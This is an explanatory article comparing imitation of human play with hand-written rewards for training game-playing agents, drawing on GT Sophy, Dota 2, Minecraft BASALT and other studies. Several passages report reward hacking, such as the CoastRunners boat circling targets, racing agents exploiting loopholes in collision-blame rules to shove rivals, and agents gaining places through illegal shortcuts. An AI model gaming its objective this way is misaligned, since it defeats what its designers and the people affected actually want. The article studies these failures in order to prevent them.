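# Imitating human players or optimising a hand-written reward: which makes game-playing AI behave as people expect?

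## What are the two ways of training a game-playing AI?

A game-playing AI is a program that picks moves in a board game or works the controls in a video game. Programmers wrote the early ones largely by hand, with rules for judging a position and a procedure for looking ahead. Over the past decade or so, machine learning has replaced much of this hand-written code. The best-known example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had thought this result was at least ten years away.

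A program can learn a game by copying recorded human play or by practising to raise a score. Suppose a designer needs a computer driver for a small racing game, which has one track with walls along the edge, a handful of cars, and a checkpoint every hundred metres. She can train a network, the copying driver, to imitate recordings of people racing. Or she can write down a score, say 10 points for each checkpoint and 100 for finishing, and have another network, the points driver, practise until it collects as many points as it can.

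*Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) tests its own racing agent against two others, one that learned from demonstrations and one that learned from a racing reward in a simulator.

Both methods train a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network, and it is usually written π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. For the racing game, s might include the car's position and speed and its rivals' positions, and a might be "brake" or "steer left". Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, written θ, and the two methods adjust them towards different goals.

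### Learning from recordings

A demonstration is a recording of what a person saw and did while playing. Cut into single moments, a pile of demonstrations becomes a long list of pairs, each with a situation and the action the person took in it. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains the policy to predict the action from the situation. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the objective for games with a fixed menu of actions:

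choose θ to maximise Σᵢ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ)

The sum runs over the recorded pairs. For each one, the training program looks up the probability that the policy gave to what the person really did, takes the logarithm, and adds it to the total. (The logarithm is a convenience. It turns a product of very many small probabilities into a sum, and the same θ comes out best either way.)

If the recorded driver braked before a hairpin, a policy that gave braking a probability of 0.8 scores ln 0.8, about −0.2, for that moment, while one that gave it 0.01 scores about −4.6. The lowest scores therefore go to policies that gave almost no probability to what the person did. When people act differently in the same situation, the policy with the highest total score matches how often they choose each action. If 70% of drivers brake at some spot and 30% only lift off the accelerator, that policy gives those actions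 probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

Steering angles are continuous, so a common approach is to minimise the squared difference between the policy's angle and the person's. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* uses this method for its cloned driver. The drawback is that if half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the single angle with the smallest squared error points at the obstacle.

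The copying driver's task is to do what the recorded person did in the same spot. The formula has no terms for checkpoints, finishing or winning. The AI safety textbook chapter *Learning from imitation* says that cloning replicates the demonstrator's behaviour whatever the demonstrator's goals were. The agent can therefore pick up habits that nobody listed along with the skill. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts this as an advantage of imitation, since an agent can learn an expert's style without anyone having to engineer a reward for it, but the agent copies bad habits in the same way.

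The formula also handles every moment separately, as though the order did not matter. A copy that is nearly right at each moment can still end up somewhere else on the track. *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* (2024) makes this point about racing: unless the demonstrations cover the possible situations very thickly, matching the expert's actions typically does not reproduce the expert's path. (The general name for the underlying trouble, a gap between the situations in training and those in use, is distribution shift.)

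### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning needs no recordings. The agent acts, the game returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. What the agent maximises is the discounted total of everything still to come:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives rewards less weight the later they come. The objective is to choose the θ that maximises the expected value of G. It is an expected value because rivals and chance make the same policy earn different totals from one run to the next. With γ at 0, the agent would care only about the next reward. In Santana's example, with γ at 0.9, one point per step forever adds up to 10. Values used in practice are higher. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues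 (2025) trained drivers for Gran Turismo 7 with a discount factor of 0.9896, so a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 35% of its value.

For the points driver, this means collecting as many points as possible, preferably soon, by whatever route works. People influence its behaviour only by choosing the reward R. This kind of training takes a lot of practice. Ma and colleagues report that one production-level version of GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level driver for the same game, takes about ten days to train on a graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

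In self-play, an agent trains with or against copies or earlier versions of itself, so the opposition improves as the agent does. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, shogi and Go this way, without using human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how its neural network started with random parameters and how each finished game was scored by the rules as −1, 0 or +1. Each update brought the network's predictions closer to those results, and its move probabilities closer to those produced by a look-ahead search.

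### Where the reward comes from

AlphaZero's reward comes directly from the game's rules. It specifies winning exactly, and a designer can hardly get it wrong, but it carries no information about anything else. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* that a crushing win earns the same reward as a narrow one, and a quick win the same as a slow one, so superhuman programs often play slack moves once victory looks safe and occasionally lose their lead.

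They tested this on a toy game in which two chess kings try to pass each other on a board three squares wide and nine long. Agents trained only on the game's result were slow to unlearn moves that ran out the clock against a perfect opponent, and at the end of training they still did not hold out as long as they could in lost positions. Losing sooner did not lower their reward, since a loss in 10 moves and a loss in 20 both count −1.

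A reward of 1 for first place in the racing game would have the same gap, because it would not distinguish a clean pass from a shove into the wall. It would also teach a beginner almost nothing, because beginners never come first. Even lap time arrives too rarely to learn from easily, which is why *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaced it with progress along the track, which the program can measure at any moment. The checkpoints in the small racing game serve the same purpose.

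Designers who add intermediate rewards have to choose which events to score and how many points each is worth. In the battle game Dota 2, OpenAI's agents received 5 points for winning, −1 when their own hero died and 0.006 for each unit of gold, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Picking up one item, the Aegis, also earned 5 points, as much as winning.

*Gym-μRTS* (2021), which covers a simple strategy game, uses a hand-picked list of rewards, including 10 points for a win and 4 for each combat unit produced. Three units are therefore worth more than a win, before discounting, so an agent may earn more reward by doing something other than winning. Researchers usually call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

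Racing rewards have also grown long. The one in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) has eight terms. Two reward progress and overtaking. The other six penalise cutting corners, hitting barriers, touching other cars (one fixed penalty and one that grows with the difference in speed), and jerky or inconsistent steering. The barrier penalty exists because a car can bounce off a wall to turn faster, a tactic a human instructor would not think to forbid. Ma and colleagues remark that most people recognise "good sportsmanship" when they see it but find it hard to express as a number.

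*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to choose reward weights. The researchers asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set eight weights for a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Participants could watch clips that showed which landings an expert preferred. Those who worked without an alignment score changed their weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in only 20% of attempts. Those who had the score changed their weights 44 times on average, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. The groups had only five and six people, so the exact gap means little. But without the score, specialists with a simple game and a ready-made list of terms still mostly failed to write a reward that captured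 what one expert wanted.

A third option is to learn the reward from people's demonstrations or from their choices between clips of play. Muslimani and colleagues later did this for driving styles in Gran Turismo 7.

### What "as people expect" can mean

"Expect" can refer to a prediction (expecting rain), a firm wish (expecting a guest to be on time), or a standard of skill (expecting a professional to play well). An agent that behaves as people expect may therefore be one whose actions they can predict, one that does what they want, or one that plays competently.

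Some racing agents drive well but not as people expect. The agent in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) beat the fastest human lap while taking lines that the human record-holder did not take. On the straights at Monza, for example, it ran much closer to the kerb. This would satisfy a designer who wanted fast laps, but a rival who judges gaps by where people usually drive would probably misjudge the car.

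*Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent trained with a fixed penalty for touching the wall. The agent either ignored the penalty or, when the penalty was strong enough, braked fully and stood still, which was predictable but not what anyone wanted.

An AI driver trained to imitate rough amateurs would lap at an ordinary pace and push against other amateurs' cars in the corners. Those amateurs could predict its driving well, but whether people want an AI that drives this way depends on who they are.

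The designer wants the game to work and the players to come back. A teammate needs to know what the agent will do next. An opponent may want a fair fight but isn't entitled to know the agent's moves in advance. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023) gives the example of football, where players try to be predictable to their teammates and unpredictable to their opponents. Opponents also care how the agent gets its skill. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) warns that a bot that works out hidden information too efficiently can look like a cheat even when it is playing fair, so a more competent agent can leave an opponent less satisfied.

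People watching a character may judge it by appearances alone. In experiments with a military game, *Breaking Players' expectations* (2025) found that players rated characters as more intelligent and believable when their behaviour fitted their role. Players rated submissive civilians highly and submissive soldiers poorly, though both were submissive in the same way.

### Measuring strength and likeness

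Much of the evidence from games rests on two numbers. The Elo rating measures competence. Players gain points by winning and lose them by losing, more when the result is an upset, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score between their owners:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A draw counts as half a win. A player with a 100-point rating lead has an expected score of 64%, and a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 76%. Only the difference between ratings matters, and only within the same pool of players, so a program's rating from games against its own earlier versions can't be compared with a rating on a chess website.

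Move-matching accuracy measures how closely a model plays like people, as the share of recorded positions in which its first choice is the move the person made. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, applied it to chess by asking which move a human will make instead of the usual question of which move a player should make. They used games from the website Lichess to build nine test sets of 10,000 games each, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. They excluded openings, which players often memorise, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock, leaving roughly half a million positions per set.

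No model should be expected to score near 100%, because a single model has one first choice, while a beginner and an expert tend to play different moves in the same position, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note. Where people split evenly between two moves, the best possible accuracy is 50%. The measure is also coarser than the cloning objective, because a model that gives the human move a probability of 45% and another move 46% scores nothing for that position. It also measures how well a model predicts people, whereas a teammate or rival has to predict the model. Using it to judge how well people can predict the model assumes that they most easily foresee what they might have done themselves.

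An AI's playing strength can change with little effect on how closely its play resembles a human's. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited the chess engine Stockfish to looking 11, 13 or 15 half-moves ahead. The three versions differ considerably in strength but matched human moves almost equally often.

Neither number measures whether the agent does what people want. Researchers assess that with questionnaires, judges or rough substitutes. Ma and colleagues, for example, measured sportsmanship by the seconds a car spends touching other cars or off the track. They also had ten people who knew Gran Turismo 7 compare pairs of drivers against one instruction, to win while obeying the rules and racing in a sporting way. The judges agreed 78.5% of the time, so in about one comparison in five no driver could have satisfied them all.

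## Can a hand-written reward say what players want?

Most people think the aim of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets laid out along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on that score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it still scored on average 20% higher than human players.

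The researchers had included the game in a racing benchmark because they assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. It more or less does for human players, presumably because they already want to finish, but the agent was given only the score. OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one remedy, since nearly everyone who plays tries to complete the course, and thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

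The obvious remedy, a bigger reward for finishing, can easily fail, as a simplified version of the game with invented numbers shows. Suppose that circling earns 30 points every 10 seconds, that crossing the finish line earns 500 points and ends the episode, and that the episode otherwise stops after 180 seconds. A boat that enters the lagoon can't get back to the course in time to finish, so it can't do both. Ignoring discounting, a boat that circles throughout earns 18 × 30 = 540 points, more than the 500 for finishing, so circling is the better choice under this reward.

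If the designer raises the finishing bonus to 600, finishing scores 60 points more than circling. But if somebody later extends the time limit to 240 seconds, perhaps to give slow beginners a chance, circling scores 24 × 30 = 720, and a newly trained agent goes back to the lagoon even though the reward hasn't changed. The bonus has to be more than three times the time limit in seconds, and a designer who thinks of 600 as "plenty for finishing" has no particular reason to know that.

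Even if the boat could leave the lagoon, a finishing bonus of any size wouldn't make it head straight for the finish, because the bonus is worth the same whenever the boat finishes. With the finish line 60 seconds away and a limit of 180 seconds, the best plan would be to circle for two minutes, collect 360 points, and then finish. A penalty of more than 3 points for every second on the water would make it better to finish right away.

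### Hints that leave the goal alone

Shaping rewards are extra rewards that guide an agent towards a distant goal. The checkpoints in the small racing game are one example. DeepMind (2020) treats the CoastRunners targets as an example that went wrong, because the points for hitting them changed which policy was best.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one family of shaping rewards can't do this. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives every situation a number, for instance a higher one the closer the boat is to the finish. Whenever the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward of

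γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Moving somewhere better earns points and moving back costs points.

If γ = 1 and a boat circles through three spots with potentials of 5, 8 and 6, the first leg earns 8 − 5 = 3, the second 6 − 8 = −2, and the third 5 − 6 = −1, which adds up to zero. The total is zero on any loop, because each spot's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure.

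Over a whole episode, all the potentials in the shaping rewards cancel except those of the first and last situations. The method requires the designer to set the potential to zero once the episode is over, so the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(start) whatever the agent did. With γ below 1, the intermediate potentials still cancel in the discounted total. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected reward from a given start by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

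This property makes the method safe, but it also means the method can't supply a preference that the designer left out. In the 180-second example, if the starting point has a potential of 40, circling drops from 540 points to 500 and finishing drops from 500 to 460, so the boat still circles. A potential can help an agent find the best policy under the original reward sooner, but if that reward ranks the wrong policy first, adding a potential won't correct the ranking.

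Potential-based shaping would have solved only half of the CoastRunners problem. If the target points had taken this form, the boat would have gained nothing by circling. But the game had no separate reward for finishing the course, so someone would still have had to realise that finishing mattered and add one.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the method with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot. The robot learned only marginally faster with it, but the results depended much less on how the researchers scaled the reward terms. This is a practical advantage, because specialists struggle to choose weights even for a simple landing game.

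### When the task is right and the style is wrong

An agent can also do its assigned job exactly and still look wrong. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes an agent that had to reach a goal behind two walls and earned reward for getting closer as fast as possible. It learned to take the shortest path, bumping into the walls and dragging along them. To show how this would look in a finished game, the researchers steered a character from the action game Bleeding Edge the same way by hand, and the movement looked jarring.

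They wanted the agent to take the more central path that a human player would probably take. A penalty for being close to a wall is easy to write, but when they weighted it too heavily, the agent swung much too wide. With another bad mix of weights, it went to the point farthest from any wall and ignored the goal. How close the agent should stay to walls also depends on the game. In a stealth game, a designer might want characters to creep along the edges of buildings.

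The team eventually trained a network to score style from a designer's choices instead of writing a formula for it. The designer looked at pairs of clips and picked the one closer to the desired movement, and 50 comparisons were enough for this small task. When the team first added the style score to the task reward, the agent optimised for style and stopped reaching the goal. The team then put the score into potential-based form and reports that the agent did well on both style and the task.

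That result is a little puzzling. If the shaping leaves the best policy for the task unchanged, and that policy scrapes along the wall, then an agent trained for long enough should go back to scraping. The agent may have kept the style because the researchers only fine-tuned an already competent agent, or because their learned score kept changing during training, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

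Another of their tools openly changes the agent's objective. The designer sets the worst acceptable task performance, say 15 seconds to reach the goal, and the program raises the weight on style until the agent hits that limit. When the designer allowed no extra time, the agent stayed near the walls. The more extra time it had, the farther it moved towards the middle. So the central path did take longer, and a person had to decide how much extra time to allow for it.

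### Writing down sportsmanship

GT Sophy, Sony's racing agent, is a much stronger case for written rewards. It learned without human demonstrations, became faster than the best human players, and had to obey a code of manners that nobody had fully written down. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, give the reward as a hand-tuned weighted sum of these terms:

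| Term | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the centre line; nothing while the car is off course |
| Off-course penalty | Time with at least three tyres out of bounds, multiplied by the square of the speed |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall, multiplied by the square of the speed |
| Tyre-slip penalty | How far the tyres slide away from the direction in which they point |
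| Passing bonus | Metres gained on nearby cars, or lost to them |
| Any-collision penalty | A fixed amount for contact with another car, whoever caused it |
| Rear-end penalty | The square of the speed difference when the agent hits a car in front |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | A fixed extra amount for contact that is probably the agent's fault |

The mix of reward terms varied by track. Only the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars pass 300 km/h, had the unsporting-collision penalty. It also had a gentler off-course penalty and no tyre-slip term.

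The team added several terms because a simpler reward failed. With the progress term alone, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it and collect a large reward without risking a crash, so the team added the passing bonus. That bonus turns negative when an opponent gains ground. Wurman and colleagues say they included this penalty to stop an agent from repeatedly dropping back and overtaking the same car, much as the boat circled its targets. The loss from dropping back cancels the gain from overtaking, as in potential-based shaping.

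The reward easily produced speed. Sophy could get round a track after a few hours of training and was faster than 95% of the players in a reference set within a day or two. It then spent nine or more days, and over 45,000 hours of driving, cutting tenths of a second from its lap times. In July 2021 three of the world's top drivers tried to beat those times, one on each track, and all three failed. One of them, Igor Fraga, said the agent carried more speed into corners on a kind of line that drivers had never realised was possible. A policy cloned from the best drivers' recordings would have had no examples of that line to copy.

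Sportsmanship was much harder to capture in a reward. Racing rules tolerate a little accidental contact, and stewards (the referees) judge the rest in context, including its effect on the cars involved. The game signalled to the agent that two cars had touched, but not who was to blame. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes three attempts to work around this.

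The team began by penalising every collision. This penalised the agent even for crashes that other drivers caused, and it began to drive timidly, braking when opponents came near and giving way to them. To show the effect, the researchers trained one agent with very large penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for everyone to pass, and drove on alone.

They then tried to penalise the agent only for collisions it caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand, based on the data they had and conversations with stewards. Every version had a loophole that let the agent hit an opponent without a penalty. In an internal test a little over a week before the first public race, their agents shoved cars aside and blocked so aggressively that the feedback was that the stewards would disqualify them.

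The version that worked combined the two approaches. It applied a small penalty to any contact, which closed the loopholes, and larger penalties to clear offences, such as ramming a car from behind or sideswiping it on a straight. Because the larger penalties provided most of the deterrence, the blanket penalty could stay small enough for the agent to keep racing close to other cars. At the July event, the Sophy cars received two collision infractions and one warning, slightly worse than the humans' one infraction, but none were disqualified.

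When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision terms from the reward, the agents became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. The agents' behaviour also depended on their training opponents. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, while those that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and stopped being competitive.

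Plain self-play failed too. People sometimes brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would, and an agent that has raced only copies of itself doesn't anticipate this and hits them from behind. The team eventually chose the training opponents by hand.

### From a loss in July to a win in October

On 2 July 2021, a team of four copies of Sophy raced a team of four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers, and the humans won 86 points to 70. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the loss to three faults.

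Each July agent had two policies, one for driving alone and one for driving in traffic. One car spun off the track when its agent switched to the traffic policy in the middle of a corner. That policy was suited to a more cautious line and couldn't handle the speed the car was already going. The team replaced both policies with a single, deeper network.

Sophy also failed to catch the leaders, even though its solo laps were fast enough. It slowed down whenever a car was 40 to 80 metres ahead, which it had rarely encountered in training. It relied too heavily on an input that showed only whether a car was within 75 metres, so the team removed that input and added training on closing such gaps.

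On the last lap, Sophy overtook Tomoaki Yamanaka, but braked when he fought back and let him through. Sophy's training opponents had been too slow to fight back after it passed them, so the team built better ones. The team also added a test for this kind of timidity and discarded policies that failed it.

In the rematch on 21 October, Sophy won by 104 points to 52. Wurman and colleagues mention small changes to some rewards, but the main fixes were to the network, its inputs, the practice situations, the opponents and the tests. A designer who saw a Sophy car brake needlessly might have blamed the collision penalties and lowered them. That would have left the gaps in its training and probably made the agent drive more aggressively.

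The start at Sarthe did need work on the reward. All eight cars set off from a standstill and reached a tight chicane almost at once. Eight Sophys could get through it fairly smoothly, but some cars always bumped when humans were in the pack. The team tried many variations of the reward until its test drivers accepted one, then used the resulting policy only for the first 2,100 metres before switching to a slightly more competitive one. Even so, the Sophy that started at the front hit a human driver in the chicane, slid off and fell to last place before recovering to win the race.

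Sophy's good behaviour depended on human selection as well as the reward. During training the team saved thousands of policies, which differed slightly in skill and behaviour. Automatic tests narrowed them down, and then a committee studied rankings, plots and videos and picked those that seemed most competitive and best behaved. The finalists raced test drivers, whose opinions informed the final choice. Sophy is good evidence that a hand-written reward can produce well-mannered racing when experienced people also choose among the resulting policies, but weaker evidence of what the reward would produce alone.

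*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, a later paper, takes its reward for racing against several opponents from Wurman and colleagues. Written terms make this kind of reuse easier because another team can read them, see what each is for and drop the ones it doesn't need. That is much harder with habits stored in the weights of a cloned network.

### Paying for teamwork and for variety

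OpenAI Five, the team of agents that beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019, shows how a written reward can express a social aim. Its agents earned weighted points for events such as gaining gold, and a setting called team spirit controlled how far they shared them. If hero i earns ρᵢ points by its own actions and the five heroes earn ρ̄ on average, then hero i receives

(1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ, the team spirit, lies between 0 and 1. Say one hero earns 5 points and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 1. With τ at 0, the scorer keeps all 5. With τ at 0.5, it receives 3 and each teammate receives 0.5. With τ at 1, everyone receives 1, and no agent gains by grabbing a reward that a teammate could have had.

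OpenAI ultimately wanted agents to share rewards fully, but it kept τ lower early in training so that each agent got a clearer signal about its own play. The formula covers one part of being a good teammate, valuing a teammate's reward as much as one's own, but it has no term for being easy to follow or for doing what a human partner expects.

Variety is another thing that a reward for winning fails to produce. A game may need cautious and reckless characters, or a stand-in who plays like the person who has just lost their connection. Cilan and Özgövde (2025), in *UBCL*, get different styles from one network without any human recordings. They built a small arena game in which two teams of two collect coins, pick up diamonds near deadly computer-controlled characters, and attack each other. They describe a player's style with six numbers between 0 and 1:

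- the shares of the player's score that come from coins, from diamonds and from kills (three numbers)
- the total score, relative to a theoretical maximum
- the average distance from the teammate
- the share of the map that the player has visited

At the start of each training game, every agent receives a random target for these six numbers. Its reward at each step is

λ × (previous distance to the target − current distance to the target) / (length of the target vector)

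where λ is a constant, set to 10. Moving towards the target style and away again earns nothing overall, so this reward cancels around loops too. But no other reward lies underneath it, and the distance left at the end still counts. Ignoring discounting, an agent that starts with all six numbers at zero earns 10 if it hits the target exactly and 5 if it gets halfway there. The division matters because extreme styles have longer vectors. Without it they would offer more reward than moderate ones, and training would favour them.

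After 200 million steps, or about 5,500 hours of play, the network could act as an aggressive player, a collector or an explorer on request. An agent trained only to maximise its score settled into a single style, close to the collector. The researchers also tested an older method that takes reward weights as input, and its agents clustered at the extremes. A designer can use a target to specify that 40% of the score should come from kills, whereas a larger weight on kills only encourages more of them.

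The method controlled some numbers better than others. Agents had the most trouble keeping the requested distance from a teammate, who was pursuing a different target, and they wandered more than requested. Cilan and Özgövde acknowledge that somebody has to choose the measures, and that their six leave out things like how smoothly a player moves. To imitate a real person, the designer would compute the six numbers from one or more of that person's games and use them as the target. The researchers have not yet run a study with human players, so nobody knows whether a friend would recognise the imitation.

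### What a repair costs

Each repair to the reward needs someone to notice the fault and someone to express it as a quantity the program can measure. Sony had unusually good help with both. The game's developer lent its offices and skilled drivers, stewards explained their decisions, and a retired competitive player pointed out the situations that mattered on each track. Even so, Peter Wurman, who led the project, said on the Gran Turismo website that the team had underestimated how hard sportsmanship would be. In a later Sony AI retrospective, researcher Alisa Devlic recalls that the team had neither precisely defined rules nor a dataset to learn from.

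Some faults appear only when the agent's purpose changes. In exhibition races, Sophy sometimes put two tyres on the grass, which is legal in the game. When Sony prepared the agent for Gran Turismo 7, the game's developer wanted it to be a model of racing style, and real race cars can't quite drive like that. Team members told Digital Trends that they changed the agent so that it stayed within the lines more. This fault was easy to measure, but the team never found a formula for blame in a collision and instead wrote penalties that worked well enough.

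After adding the new term, the designers have to train the agent again, which takes a long time. Fixing one fault can also bring back another. For example, the rules about blame made the agent less timid but also made it too aggressive.

Language models can take over part of this work. Ma and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same one-sentence instruction about sporting racing that their human judges used, and a description of what the game's software can measure. GPT-4o wrote ten candidate rewards per round. The system trained agents on five of them, and GPT-4.1 compared the agents' driving and picked the best. One of the researchers watched the winner and wrote comments for the next round. After four rounds, the system trained a final agent in full.

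The researchers ran the whole process ten times, and all ten final agents stayed within limits on contact and time off the track. Those limits were based on Sophy's own driving. Three of the agents finished higher on average than Sophy. The rewards that did well didn't particularly resemble Sony's. The system also produced agents that raced in reverse and agents that drifted through corners, each from a one-sentence request.

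When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of the ten final agents stayed within the limits. Both models are now old, and a current one might do much better. In this experiment, a language model could do most of the writing, but the results were reliable only when a person watched the driving and pointed out what was wrong.

The limits also had to be chosen carefully. Earlier work had counted only contact with other cars. Ma and colleagues also counted time off the track after they found that some of their agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts.

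## What do human demonstrations show that a reward leaves out?

Sony's engineers never found a formula for blame in a collision, but skilled drivers mostly race cleanly without one. It is tempting, then, to skip the formula and train the agent on recordings of people who already behave as the designer would like. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Players have preferences that they cannot fully put into words (tacit preferences).
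2. These preferences affect how they play.
3. Recordings of their play therefore contain traces of the preferences.
4. A model that reproduces the play reproduces the traces too.

If all four are true, an agent could respect a preference that nobody on the design team had thought of.

Human demonstrations show pace, for example. Someone exploring a ruin with a friend walks, stops to look at things and waits for the friend to catch up, while an agent rewarded for reaching the exit has no reason to do any of this. Players also tend to leave a teammate some room in a narrow corridor, though few could say how much, or how the distance changes once shooting starts.

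Demonstrations also show a group's conventions. In one group of regular teammates, the first player through a door might always go left. Going right would work just as well if everyone did it, so an agent that has never trained on this group's play could easily settle on right.

A reward for buildings is even harder to write. A program can check that a house has four walls, a roof and a door, but a windowless box made of dirt passes that test. Most players would say the box isn't finished. If a designer asked them what rule was missing, they would probably list several and then think of exceptions.

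### Four Minecraft tasks without a score

Minecraft, a game in which players dig up blocks and build things with them, has been the main testing ground for this idea. A competition called MineRL BASALT began there in 2021. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that the organisers wanted tasks built on ideas that a program can't easily identify. They chose four:

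- find a cave and stop once inside it
- build a beautiful waterfall on a mountain, then find a good spot and take a picture of it
- build a pen beside a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village
- build a house in the style of the village, in a suitable place, again without harming the village

The organisers supplied no reward function. They gave the teams recordings of people doing the tasks and let them use any method. Human judges then watched two videos of the same task from the same starting point and picked the better attempt. The organisers turned these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a relative rating system like Elo.

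In the first year, even the best entries found caves far less often than people do, and all the entries scored about the same on the house. The second competition drew 63 teams. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report its results from 3,049 comparisons by 65 judges, who also rated two expert human players and an agent that acted at random. These are some of the scores:

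| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

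The cloning baseline was a large Minecraft model, Video PreTraining, that the organisers had trained further on recordings of each task. UniTeam's program imitated people more literally. It searched the recordings for the moment most like the current one and copied what the player did next, until the two situations became too different or 128 steps had passed.

GoUp used imitation mainly for walking around. The team trained image detectors to spot caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops, and wrote scripts for what to do on arrival. It built the house with fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors. GoUp had its biggest leads on the waterfall and house tasks, where much of the work is construction that can be scripted. UniTeam beat it at finding caves, which mostly requires wandering and looking.

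The judges also answered more specific questions, which *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) published along with the recordings. GoUp's agent came closer to the human players' rate of making waterfalls than its other results would suggest, but it was much worse than they were at choosing a good location and taking a good picture. The script covered the part of the request that is easy to state. That fits the argument for imitation, but the judges still preferred GoUp's waterfalls overall to those of the agents that relied more on imitation. Those agents hadn't learned enough about beauty from the recordings to win.

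The top three entries didn't optimise a hand-written reward either, so the competition is better evidence about imitation and scripting than about imitation and rewards.

The team that won in 2021 had already tested how much of its success came from copying people. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) compared four kinds of player: a pure clone, a scripted agent that explored at random, a hybrid with the same scripts but cloned navigation, and recorded humans. Seven people made 268 comparisons and rated the humans most human-like, at 36.4, followed by the hybrid at 26.9, the scripted agent at 26.0 and the clone at 20.1.

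So the agent that learned only from people looked less human than one that wandered at random and followed a script. Goecks and colleagues attribute this to water and other obstacles, because the scripted and hybrid agents had a routine for escaping from water and the imitation agent didn't. The imitation agent was also weak by later standards, with only 40 to 80 recordings per task to learn from.

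On the waterfall task, the same judges rated the humans much slower than the hybrid, at 18.9 against 28.9. The humans had spent longer looking for the best spot. Their care about the view appeared in the recordings as extra time, which a reward for finishing quickly would have trained an agent to cut.

Imitation has improved a good deal since. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes Mirror, a system that learns from videos of people playing, without a reward or any record of which keys they pressed. A video model predicts what the next frames would look like if an expert were playing. A second network, which starts with random settings, picks key presses and mouse movements that might produce those frames. The agent tries them, and the second network trains on what actually happened.

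After five hours of practice in the game, Mirror had the highest success rates of the methods compared on the cave and waterfall tasks, and it beat every rival that didn't use hand-written rules. According to Ryu and colleagues, no earlier agent had succeeded at the waterfall task from learned behaviour alone. They measured success with written criteria rather than human judges, and nobody has asked people whether they like the agent's waterfalls.

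### Style before strength at Electronic Arts

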